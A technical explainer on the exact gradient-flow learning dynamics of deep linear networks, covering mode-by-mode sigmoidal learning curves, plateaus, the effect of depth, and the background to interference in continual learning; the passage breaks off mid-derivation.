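# Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks and what they imply for interference

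## Linear networks, gradient descent and interference: the background

A deep linear network is an artificial neural network that only multiplies its input by several matrices of adjustable weights, one after another. An ordinary network also applies a nonlinear function between the matrices, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and this lets it compute more than weighted sums. Deep linear networks lack this ability, so they are poor tools, but they are interesting for how they learn. Training changes all the matrices at once, each change depends on the state of the other matrices, and the error often stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly, much as it does in ordinary networks. In some cases, though, an exact formula describes the course of learning in a deep linear network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*,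 derived formulas for calculating, from the statistics of the training data, how long a network takes to learn each part of a task.

Those times also matter for interference. A network trained on new data often gets worse at what it learned from old data, because it uses the same weights for both. How much it loses should depend on how quickly the new data change those weights and how long the network trains on the new data before the old data return. In linear networks, we can calculate both quantities.

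### Two matrices, one map

Write the input as a vector $x$ and the network's output as $\hat y$. A network with $D$ weight matrices computes

$$\hat y = W_D W_{D-1}\cdots W_1 x .$$

The depth $D$ is the number of weight matrices. A network with $D=1$ is shallow, and one with $D=2$ has a single hidden layer. Papers define depth differently. Saxe and his co-authors count layers of units, so their "three layer network" has $D=2$.

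Multiplying the matrices together gives one matrix that does the same job. For example,

$$W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,2)$ becomes $(2,3)$ after the first matrix and $(5,3)$ after the second, and the product matrix takes it to $(5,3)$ directly. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) explains that people found linear units uninteresting both because layers collapse into a single matrix in this way and because most interesting functions are not linear. But infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product, since $W_2C$ and $C^{-1}W_1$ multiply to $W_2W_1$ for any invertible matrix $C$. Depth starts to matter during training, which selects one of these pairs.

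Suppose the map to be learned is the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix $I$, which leaves its input unchanged, and let the error be half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the network's map and those of $I$. For a shallow network, the error is convex in the weights, with the shape of a bowl with one lowest point. Convex means that as the weights move in a straight line from one setting to another, the error never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Now suppose the network's map is the product of two weight matrices. The error is zero when both matrices are $I$ and when both are $-I$, but halfway between these settings both matrices are zero, so their product is zero and the error is 1. The error is therefore not convex in the weights, although it is convex in the product.

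Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a general proof that the error of a deep linear network is not convex in its weights unless a network that always outputs zero is already the best one. When all weights are zero, the gradient of the error is zero, because the gradient for each matrix has the other matrices as factors. A convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so if the error were convex, no network could do better than the one with all weights zero.

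### Gradient descent and the unit of time

Gradient descent trains a network by computing the slope of the error with respect to every weight and moving each weight a small way downhill. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of the move. In the simplest case, a single weight $w$ has to reach a target $s$, the error is $\tfrac12(s-w)^2$, and each step adds $\eta(s-w)$ to the weight. The gap to the target shrinks by the factor $1-\eta$ per step, so with $\eta=0.01$ the gap halves in about 69 steps.

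Theorists prefer to let the steps become infinitely small, which turns the rule into a differential equation, the gradient flow:

$$\tau\frac{dw}{dt}=s-w,\qquad \tau=\frac1\eta .$$

Here $t$ still counts steps, and the time constant $\tau$ sets the unit for learning times. The gap now shrinks as $e^{-t/\tau}$ and halves after $\tau\ln 2$, or 69.3 steps, so the approximation introduces almost no error at this learning rate. It fails at large learning rates. Above $\eta=2$, each step overshoots the target by more than the gap it started from, so the weight diverges, which never happens under the differential equation. Cohen and Razin point out that many results for gradient flow carry over to steps of finite size, with some extra work.

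### Correlation matrices and modes

For a whole training set of inputs $x^\mu$ with desired outputs $y^\mu$, the usual error is half the sum of $\|y^\mu-\hat y^\mu\|^2$ over the examples. Working out its slope shows that gradient descent depends on the data through two matrices only:

$$\Sigma_{xx}=\sum_\mu x^\mu x^{\mu\top},\qquad \Sigma_{yx}=\sum_\mu y^\mu x^{\mu\top}.$$

The input correlation matrix $\Sigma_{xx}$ records how the inputs vary and which of them vary together. The input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma_{yx}$ records which inputs go with which outputs. (Some papers average over the examples instead of adding them up, which only rescales the learning rate.) For one hidden layer, gradient flow reads

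$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\right)W_1^\top .$$

The term in brackets is what remains to be learned. Each matrix changes in proportion to this term times the other matrix, so when both matrices are small, both change slowly, however large the remaining error. In a shallow network, the weights change in proportion to the bracketed term alone.

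The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, breaks $\Sigma_{yx}$ into simple pieces. Take two animals as inputs, a canary coded as $(1,0)$ and a salmon coded as $(0,1)$, and three properties as outputs: moves, flies, swims. The canary moves and flies, and the salmon moves and swims. Then $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the identity, and

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
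=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}
+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\ \tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each piece on the right is a mode, which pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs. The first mode pairs "either animal" with "moves, and perhaps flies or swims". The second pairs "canary rather than salmon" with "flies rather than swims". In symbols, $\Sigma_{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha q_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$, where the input patterns $v_\alpha$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the output patterns $q_\alpha$. The number $s_\alpha$ is the mode's correlation strength, which is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ for the first mode and 1 for the second.

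The mode strength, $u_\alpha=q_\alpha^\top W_D\cdots W_1v_\alpha$, measures how much of a mode the network has learned. If the inputs are whitened ($\Sigma_{xx}$ is the identity), learning is complete when every $u_\alpha$ equals its $s_\alpha$, and an unlearned mode contributes $\tfrac12s_\alpha^2$ to the error. An untrained network with zero output therefore has an error of 2 on the animals. Once it has learned the first mode and nothing of the second, its error is 0.5. For each animal, it then outputs 1 for moving, 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming.

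### The error surface

If the error is not convex, gradient descent might get trapped in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that is not the best but that no small change improves. By the late 1980s, simulations had led several researchers to believe that this seldom happened in practice. Baldi and Hornik studied the linear case because nobody had an analytical result to support that belief. For networks with one hidden layer, they found all the points where the slope is zero, under mild conditions on the data. With whitened inputs, the network at each of these points has learned some modes perfectly and the others not at all. The only choice of modes that gives a minimum is the strongest ones, as many as the hidden layer can hold. Every other choice gives a saddle point, where the error falls in some directions and rises in others.

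If the animal network has a single hidden unit, it can learn only one mode. Its error surface is flat where it has learned nothing (error 2), only the second mode (1.5), or only the first (0.5). The last is the minimum. The other two are saddle points, from which the error can still decrease, though the descent may be slow. In a conference paper from the same period, Baldi noted that the saddle points with the lowest error are the hardest to leave because fewer directions lead downhill from them.

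The 1989 paper only asserts that the main features persist with more than one hidden layer. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that they do for squared error and any depth and widths, again with conditions on the data. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) drops those conditions and allows any convex differentiable error function if the hidden layers are wide enough. Kawaguchi also found that from $D=3$ on, some saddle points have no downward curvature. For example, in a chain of single weights with target 1, raising every weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the error from 0.5 by about 0.01 if there are two weights, but only by about 0.001 if there are three. Kawaguchi extended his theorem to nonlinear networks too, but only by assuming that the input doesn't affect which units are active, which isn't true of any trained network.

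These theorems guarantee that some small change to the weights will lower the loss unless it is already at its global minimum. The 2013 solution gives the time gradient descent takes, which the theorems leave open.

### Interference

Interference is the loss of performance on some data caused by weight updates made on other data. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) traces the discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) gives a deliberately simple example. Task A maps the input $(1,0)$ to 1 and $(0,1)$ to 0, and task B swaps the outputs. Forgetting is the rise in the task A error during training on task B. A shallow linear network learns the weights $(1,0)$ for A and then $(0,1)$ for B, so its error on A rises from 0 to 1, twice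 the error of a network that has learned nothing.

No weights could satisfy both tasks there, so some loss was inevitable, but interference can also occur when the tasks are compatible. Suppose task A requires output 1 on $(1,0)$, and task B requires output 0 on $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length 1 and is at 45 degrees to A's input. The weights $(1,-1)$ would satisfy both. But gradient descent on B can only move the weights along B's input, so if it starts from A's solution $(1,0)$, it converges to $(0.5,-0.5)$. This halves the output on A's input. If the two inputs were at right angles, training on B would not change that output.

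Forgetting depends on how much the new update changes the outputs on the old inputs. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives an exact measure of forgetting for networks that train only a last linear layer on top of fixed features, and finds that interference can be removed when the two tasks occupy disjoint parts of the feature space. In a network with a hidden layer, two orthogonal inputs may still produce similar activity in the hidden units, so that an update to $W_2$ made for one changes the output for the other.

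### How long a data stream remembers

Real data seldom arrive as one block of task A followed by one block of task B. A simple model of a stream that goes back and forth is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Let the stream draw its examples from source A or source B, and at each step let it switch source with probability $p$, with $p$ at most one half. The chance of finding it at its present source $k$ steps later is

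$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2p)^k .$$

For small $p$ the second term falls off as $e^{-2pk}$, so correlations between present and future decay over about $1/(2p)$ steps. This is the chain's mixing time, the timescale over which the distribution of later samples approaches the long-run distribution, here half A and half B. With $p=0.01$ the mixing time is 50 steps. The chance that the stream is at its present source is 68% after 50 steps and 51% after 200. An average run of one source lasts $1/p$, or 100 steps, twice the mixing time. Textbooks often define mixing time by a fixed distance from the long-run distribution, which changes only the constant. Their usual threshold gives 35 steps for this chain.

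At $p=\tfrac12$, an independent coin toss picks the task for each example, so the network in effect trains on a shuffled mixture. At very small $p$, it trains on something close to two tasks in sequence. The argument that interference depends on how the mixing time compares with the learning time applies to values of $p$ between these two extremes.

### Symbols and terms

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
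|---|---|
| $D$ | depth: the number of weight matrices |
| $s$ | correlation strength: how strongly a mode's input pattern predicts its output pattern |
| $\lambda$ | input variance along a mode; 1 for whitened inputs (the 2013 paper uses this letter for the learning rate) |
| $u$ | mode strength: how much of a mode the network has learned, from input to output |
| $\eta$, $\tau$ | learning rate, and the time constant $1/\eta$ |
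| learning time | time a mode takes to go from its starting strength to half its final strength, unless another fraction is stated |
| response time | time an already learned mode takes to follow a small change in its target |
| balanced weights | weights whose strength in a mode is the same in every layer |
| rich, lazy learning | learning that changes the hidden representation a lot, or hardly at all |
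| relearning savings | time saved when the network learns again something it had forgotten |

### Why theorists use the model

Part of the motivation for studying deep linear networks came from psychology. Connectionist models treat the mind as a network of simple units that learn from experience, and they must explain, among other things, why infants tend to learn broad distinctions between categories before finer ones. Saxe and colleagues cite earlier work in which deep linear networks reproduce this order, at least qualitatively. In *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Saxe adds a methodological reason. Depth and nonlinearity nearly always occur together in neural networks, but deep linear networks have depth without nonlinearity. Linear networks of any depth compute linear functions, so a difference in learning between a shallow and a deep one must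 come from the layers themselves.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most recent and a more ambitious case for the model. It compares deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve completely and use to build intuition about systems they cannot solve. The comparison rests on behaviours that remain when the nonlinearities are removed, including error surfaces dominated by saddle points, sharp transitions between stages that unfold at very different speeds, and a strong dependence of the final solution on the starting weights. The main alternative among solvable models is nonlinear in the data but linear in its weights. It loses most of these behaviours because its error is convex and its hidden representation does not change during training.

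Shared behaviours are weaker support than the physics analogy suggests, because two systems can both show plateaus for different reasons. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact solutions hold for gradient flow with simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. Their second argument, in a footnote, is more modest. They argue that any complete theory of deep learning has to include these networks as a special case. A general claim about learning speed or forgetting is therefore false if it fails in a deep linear network, but a claim that holds there still needs testing elsewhere.

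## One hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs: the first exact solution

With whitened inputs, $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the identity and drops out of the gradient flow for one hidden layer:

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\right)W_1^\top .$$

These equations are still coupled, and multiplying out the brackets gives products of three weights. Saxe and colleagues solved them in the 2013 paper for a special set of starting weights that splits the problem into one small equation per mode.

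*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) traces an older exact solution, a closed formula for the whole network, to a 1998 paper by Fukumizu. The formula requires balanced starting weights. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that this condition does not involve the data, whereas the 2013 solution needs starting weights that line up with the data. Fukumizu's formula is more general in that respect, but it contains exponentials and an inverse of whole matrices, while the 2013 formula contains only a single mode. This makes it hard to see from Fukumizu's formula how long any one mode takes to learn.

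### Coordinates taken from the data

Collect the input patterns $v_\alpha$ as the columns of a matrix $V$ and the output patterns $q_\alpha$ as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $\Sigma_{yx}=QSV^\top$, with the correlation strengths on the diagonal of $S$. Now define

$$\bar W_1=W_1V,\qquad \bar W_2=Q^\top W_2 .$$

This changes the coordinates of the inputs and outputs and leaves the hidden units alone. In the example with the two animals, the inputs "canary" and "salmon" give way to "either animal" and "canary rather than salmon". $V$ and $Q$ are orthogonal matrices, so they cancel against their own transposes, and the equations keep their form:

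$$\tau\frac{d\bar W_1}{dt}=\bar W_2^\top\left(S-\bar W_2\bar W_1\right),\qquad \tau\frac{d\bar W_2}{dt}=\left(S-\bar W_2\bar W_1\right)\bar W_1^\top .$$

The target is now a diagonal matrix. Two vectors, each with one entry per hidden unit, describe what the network does with mode $\alpha$. The vector $a_\alpha=W_1v_\alpha$ is the hidden activity that the mode's input pattern produces, and $b_\alpha=W_2^\top q_\alpha$ lists how strongly each hidden unit drives the mode's output pattern. Their dot product is the mode strength, $u_\alpha=a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha$.

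### Cooperation and competition

In terms of these vectors, gradient flow reads

$$\tau\frac{da_\alpha}{dt}=(s_\alpha-a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha)\,b_\alpha-\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}(a_\alpha\cdot b_\gamma)\,b_\gamma ,$$

$$\tau\frac{db_\alpha}{dt}=(s_\alpha-a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha)\,a_\alpha-\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}(b_\alpha\cdot a_\gamma)\,a_\gamma .$$

Saxe and colleagues call the first term in each line cooperative. It contains only the mode's own two vectors, $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$. While the mode strength is below $s_\alpha$, this term adds some of $b_\alpha$ to $a_\alpha$ and some of $a_\alpha$ to $b_\alpha$, so both grow and turn towards each other.

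The sums are the competitive terms. $a_\alpha\cdot b_\gamma$ measures crosstalk, which is how much of the output pattern of mode $\gamma$ appears when the network receives the input pattern of mode $\alpha$. Suppose the animal network has two hidden units, with $a_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Then the input "either animal" produces 0.6 units of "flies rather than swims", although the target is zero. Gradient descent removes this error by pushing $a_1$ and $b_2$ apart until they are at right angles.

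The error splits in the same way:

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_\alpha(s_\alpha-a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha)^2+\tfrac12\sum_{\alpha\neq\gamma}(a_\alpha\cdot b_\gamma)^2 .$$

The first sum is what the network has yet to learn about each mode, and the second is crosstalk.

### What a narrow hidden layer keeps

For the modes that a fully trained network has learned, $a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha=s_\alpha$ and the crosstalk is zero. Vectors that satisfy these conditions are linearly independent, so a hidden layer with $N$ units can learn at most $N$ modes. Baldi and Hornik had shown that the only stable solution is to learn the $N$ strongest, and the competitive terms explain why.

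Give the animal network a single hidden unit, so that the vectors become single numbers, and suppose it has learned only the weaker mode, with $s_2=1$ and $a_2=b_2=1$. Let the stronger mode, with $s_1\approx1.73$, have a trace of weight, $a_1=b_1=\delta$. Leaving out terms in $\delta^3$,

$$\tau\frac{d\delta}{dt}=(s_1-s_2)\,\delta\approx0.73\,\delta .$$

The cooperative term adds $s_1\delta$ and the competitive term subtracts $s_2\delta$. The trace grows less than half as fast as it would in an untrained network, where the factor is 1.73, but it eventually displaces the weaker mode. If the roles are exchanged, the factor is $-0.73$ and the trace dies out.

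The final map is therefore

$$W_2W_1=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}s_\alpha q_\alpha v_\alpha^\top ,$$

with the modes in order of strength. No other matrix of rank $N$ comes closer to $\Sigma_{yx}$. Martin and colleagues prove that networks reach this map with probability one from a certain kind of random start, provided that the weakest mode that fits is strictly stronger than the next one. In one of their simulations, a network with 275 hidden units trained on data with 450 modes, and at the end it had kept only the top part of the spectrum.

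### An aligned start

Competition is what makes the equations hard to solve, and the 2013 paper removes it by the choice of starting weights. Pick one unit vector $r_\alpha$ for each mode in the space of hidden activities, all of them at right angles to one another, and let both of the mode's vectors point along it:

$$a_\alpha=a\,r_\alpha,\qquad b_\alpha=b\,r_\alpha ,$$

where each mode has its own numbers $a$ and $b$. Every crosstalk product is then zero. The cooperative term pushes each vector only along its own $r_\alpha$, so the vectors never leave their directions and the crosstalk stays zero. Each mode learns as if it had a network to itself, with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Saxe, in *Models of representation learning dynamics*, a set of lecture slides, accordingly describes full networks as acting like several one-dimensional chains.

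Setting up an aligned start requires the singular value decomposition of the data, which already gives the solution, so nobody trains a network this way. The aligned start serves only to solve the equations, and simulations and later theory are needed to determine whether the result describes ordinary training.

### From two weights to one equation

What remains for each mode is a pair of equations for two numbers:

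$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2b$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate and $a^2-b^2$ keeps its starting value during training. Saxe and colleagues derive this from a symmetry. Multiplying $a$ by any nonzero number and dividing $b$ by the same number leaves the error unchanged, and Noether's theorem, a result from physics, links each such symmetry to a conserved quantity.

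On a graph of $a$ against $b$, the weights therefore move along a hyperbola until they meet the curve $ab=s$, where the error is zero. The starting weights determine which of the infinitely many factorizations of $s$ the network reaches. For $s=2$ and positive starting weights, starting with $a=b$ leads to $a=b=\sqrt2$, while starting with $a^2-b^2=3$ leads to $a=2$, $b=1$, which gives the same map from input to output.

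The mode strength is $u=ab$, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)=\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

If the weights are balanced, $a^2-b^2=0$ and the equation simplifies to

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

(The 2013 paper treats unequal $a$ and $b$ in an appendix, and a later section covers initial conditions where the difference is large.) The same steps for a shallow network give $\tau\,du/dt=s-u$. The hidden layer adds the factor $2u$, so the speed of learning depends on how much the network has already learned.

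### The learning curve and the learning time

The equation can be solved by separating the variables. Since $\frac{1}{u(s-u)}=\frac1s\left(\frac1u+\frac1{s-u}\right)$, the time a mode takes to go from strength $u_0$ to strength $u_f$ is

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2}\int_{u_0}^{u_f}\frac{du}{u(s-u)}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\left[\ln\frac{u_f}{s-u_f}-\ln\frac{u_0}{s-u_0}\right].$$

Solving for the final strength gives the whole curve:

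$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0} .$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at $u_0$ and levels off at $s$. It is often easier to use an equivalent form of this result, in which the ratio of what the network has learned to what remains, $u/(s-u)$, grows exactly exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$ throughout training.

A mode is half learned when $u_f=s/2$, and the formula then becomes $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$. *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), a shorter paper for cognitive scientists, gives it in this form. With $\tau=1000$ steps (a learning rate of 0.001) and $u_0=0.001$, a mode with $s=2$ reaches half its final strength after $250\ln1999$, or about 1,900 steps, while a mode with $s=0.5$ needs $1000\ln499$, or about 6,200.

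A shallow network that starts from the same 0.001 takes about 690 steps to learn either mode. The stronger mode has four times as far to go, but it also moves four times as fast, because its speed is proportional to the remaining gap.

| Steps | One hidden layer, $s=2$ | One hidden layer, $s=0.5$ | Shallow, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 4% | 95% |
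| 6,000 | 100% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

(The entries give mode strength as a share of its final value.)

The hidden layer mainly spreads the modes out in time, and it does not delay all of them. By step 3,000 the strong mode in the deep network has overtaken the same mode in the shallow network, because near the end of learning its remaining gap shrinks at the rate $2s/\tau$, which for $s=2$ is four times the shallow rate. With these settings, a mode with $s$ above about 6.3 also reaches the halfway point sooner in the deep network.

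### Why the ratio is 3.3

One mode in the example is four times as strong as the other, so its exponential growth is four times as fast. But the weak mode takes only 3.3 times as long to learn, because it has to grow by a smaller factor. Starting from 0.001, the strong mode has to grow by a factor of 1,000 to reach half strength, and the weak one by a factor of 250. The logarithms in the formula are 7.60 for the strong mode and 6.21 for the weak one, so the ratio of their learning times is $4\times6.21/7.60\approx3.3$.

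As the starting strength $u_0$ decreases, the two logarithms become more alike and the ratio slowly approaches 4. It is 3.6 for $u_0=10^{-6}$ and 3.8 for $u_0=10^{-12}$. The usual summary, that learning time is inversely proportional to correlation strength, is accurate up to this logarithmic factor.

The threshold for counting a mode as learned matters less. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, measure the time a mode takes to grow from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of its final strength. This time is approximately $\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$. For the two modes above, with $\epsilon=0.001$, it is 3,800 and 12,400 steps, twice the half-learning times, because the sigmoid is symmetric about its midpoint.

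Both measures assume that all modes start from about the same strength. If the weak mode starts at 0.2 instead of 0.001, it reaches half strength in about 400 steps, long before the strong one. Balanced weights and uncoupled modes do not guarantee that stronger modes are learned first, and the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) includes a counterexample.

### The plateau and the sudden rise

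While $u$ is small, the factor $s-u$ is nearly constant, so the mode strength grows exponentially. For $s=2$ it doubles every 173 steps. The first doubling, from 0.001 to 0.002, and the next few make no visible difference to the error, while a doubling near the end takes the strength from 0.5 to 1. The mode gains 0.000004 per step at the start and 500 times as much, 0.002 per step, at half strength, where it grows fastest. The error plateaus early in training because the mode, though growing exponentially, is still too small to affect it visibly.

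A shallow network can start with all its weights at zero, but for a deep network that point is a saddle, where $u$ never starts to grow. *The Optimization Trajectory of Two-Layer Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the deep network's starting weights must be small enough for the solution's assumptions to hold approximately, but large enough to keep away from the saddle.

Saxe and colleagues define the length of the transition as the time a mode would take to go from 0 to $s$ at its top speed, which is $2\tau/s$ steps. If the starting weights are small enough, the transition can be arbitrarily short compared with the half-learning time. In a shallow network, by contrast, it takes up nearly all of training, as they show in the supplement to the 2019 paper.

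But $u_0$ must be extremely small for the transition to be short compared with the time to half-learning. In the example with $s=2$, the transition lasts 1,000 steps, more than half of the 1,900 steps to half-learning. Reducing that fraction to a tenth would require $u_0$ below $10^{-17}$, because the wait grows only logarithmically as $u_0$ shrinks. Each thousandfold reduction adds about 1,700 steps.

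With $u_0=0.001$, the animal network half-learns its first mode after about 2,150 steps and its second after about 3,450. These transitions overlap so much that the error falls from 2 towards 0 without pausing at 0.5, the value it would have with only the first mode learned. With $u_0=10^{-6}$, the times are about 4,150 and 6,900, and the error plateaus near 0.5. Around step 5,200, it is 0.47 and falling at less than one-twentieth of its maximum rate.

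### Random weights and a tanh network

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on networks that violate its assumptions. Their training set had 32 mutually orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 output features. They generated the features with a tree that splits in two at each of five levels, giving one leaf per input. Each feature starts as $+1$ or $-1$ at the root and is passed down the tree, with a 10% chance of changing sign at each branch. Inputs on neighbouring branches therefore share most of their features, and the data contain modes of very different strengths.

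They trained two networks on this. One was linear and started from small random weights, so that the modes competed. The other also applied the tanh function, which smoothly squeezes every number to between $-1$ and 1. A nonlinear network has no single matrix from which to compute mode strengths, so they measured how much of each mode was present in the correlations between the network's inputs and its actual outputs.

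For both networks, the curves were sigmoids close to the predicted ones and in the predicted order, but somewhat late. Saxe and colleagues measured the delay in half-learning time as a fraction of the predicted time, for 100 random starts. They attribute the delay to competition and, in the second network, to the flattening of the tanh function as well. In their shorter 2013 paper, they ran ten random starts of a linear network on a smaller tree with 10,000 features and again found close agreement with the predictions.

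The equations suggest why the delay is modest. In a random start, the two vectors $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ of a mode are unrelated. Their sum grows while their difference shrinks, which for unrelated vectors of equal length halves the effective starting strength $u_0$. This delays learning by one doubling time, or 173 steps on top of 1,900 in the example. Competition delays the weaker modes further. Stronger modes are learned first and occupy some directions in the hidden layer, and a weak mode loses whatever starting weight it had in those directions. This loss also affects the learning time only logarithmically.

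The evidence for the tanh network is weaker. It comes from one task, whose solution a linear network can represent, and the authors expected the resemblance to depend on the problem.

For linear networks, theory has since caught up with the simulations. Martin and colleagues analyse a network with whitened inputs whose first matrix starts with small random weights, in no way aligned with the data, and whose second matrix starts at zero. As the size of the starting weights goes to zero, training separates into two phases. In the first, the network's input and output patterns turn towards those of the data while the error stays where it was. This phase takes a fixed time, however small the weights. In the second, the modes appear in order of strength, each at about

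$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac1\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ measures the squared size of the starting weights. This matches the 2013 formula except for a term that stops mattering as $\rho$ shrinks. Gradient descent thus produces the alignment that the 2013 paper had to assume, and it does so early, before the error shows any sign of it. The result is a limit, however, and some of the simulations that illustrate it use a $\rho$ of $10^{-40}$. At ordinary starting sizes the two phases overlap.

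### What "exact" assumes

The sigmoid solves the equations exactly under five conditions.

1. The inputs are whitened. Otherwise the term $W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}$ generally mixes the modes again, apart from a special case that belongs with correlated inputs. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to survive without whitening, because the terms with $\Sigma_{xx}$ are negligible while the weights are small. Their argument does not extend to the later phase, where the learning times come from.

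2. The starting weights are aligned with the modes of the data, so that the modes do not compete.

3. The weights of each mode are balanced, $a=b$. With small starting weights this matters little, because any imbalance is small too and $4u^2$ soon outgrows it under the square root. Martin's network, with one matrix at zero, starts as unbalanced as possible and still has the same learning times in the limit.

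4. The learning rate is small. In the supplement to the 2019 paper, Saxe and colleagues require that the fastest mode change little during one pass through the data, which in the units used here means that $\eta$ must be far below $1/s$ for the strongest mode. In the example $1/s$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.001, and taking finite steps changes the half-learning time by about 0.1%. The condition also covers training on one example at a time, since the weights then hardly move between examples and the updates add up to one step on the whole set.

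5. The data set is fixed. The correlation strengths $s$ and the patterns $v_\alpha$ and $q_\alpha$ must stay the same throughout training.

Training often breaks the fourth condition. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, note that networks typically train with steps too large for gradient flow to describe, and with noisy gradients computed from small random batches of examples. They derived equations that account for both effects and give the average weights and their spread over many training runs. In a deep linear network trained with large steps and small batches, these equations predicted the learning curves far better than gradient flow did.

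Noise from random batches seems to change the timing of learning more than the order. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained a network with six weight matrices on a task with five modes. With random batches, the network still learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but each took longer than with the full gradient. Their theory assumes aligned and balanced weights, as the 2013 solution does. In their experiments, its predictions held qualitatively without either assumption. The formula is therefore reliable for the number of steps at small learning rates and large batches. Outside that range, it is safer to rely on it for the order of the modes than for their timing.

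The fifth condition matters most for interference. If the data change, the network continues training from weights shaped by the old data. These weights may not be small or aligned with the new modes. Saxe and colleagues state that their solution does not describe a network that already holds substantial knowledge when learning begins.

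## Adding layers: how learning time depends on depth

Adding one hidden layer to a shallow network turns its steady progress into a plateau followed by a sudden rise. Further layers lengthen the plateau in some comparisons and shorten it in others, and one equation explains both results. Saxe and colleagues derived it in the 2013 paper by extending the aligned start to any number of weight matrices. The hidden layers may differ in width, but each matrix must pass every mode to the next without mixing it with other modes. A mode then behaves like a chain of $D$ single weights $w_1,\dots,w_D$, one per matrix, and its strength $u$ is their product.

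### One equation for every depth

Gradient flow changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the weight's influence on the product. Raising $w_i$ by a small amount raises the product by $u/w_i$ times that amount, so

$$\tau\frac{dw_i}{dt}=(s-u)\,\frac{u}{w_i}.$$

The changes in all $D$ weights add up to the change in the product:

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=(s-u)\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{u}{w_i}\right)^2 .$$

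As with one hidden layer, the differences $w_i^2-w_j^2$ keep their starting values, so weights that start equal stay equal. Each weight is then $u^{1/D}$, and each of the $D$ terms in the sum is $u^{2-2/D}$. This gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=D\,u^{2-2/D}\,(s-u).$$

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) contains a short derivation of this kind. For $D=1$, the exponent is 0 and the equation reduces to the shallow case, $\tau\,du/dt=s-u$. For $D=2$, the exponent is 1 and the equation is again $\tau\,du/dt=2u(s-u)$.

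Depth appears in the equation twice, with opposite effects. The factor $D$ speeds up learning, because more weights contribute to each change in the product. The power of $u$ slows learning early in training, when the weights are still small, because the gradient for each weight is multiplied by all the other weights.

Separating the variables gives the time a mode takes to go from $u_0$ to $u_f$:

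$$t=\frac{\tau}{D}\int_{u_0}^{u_f}\frac{du}{u^{2-2/D}\,(s-u)} .$$

We can work out the integral for any depth, though the result soon becomes unwieldy. For $D=4$ and $s=1$ it is still short:

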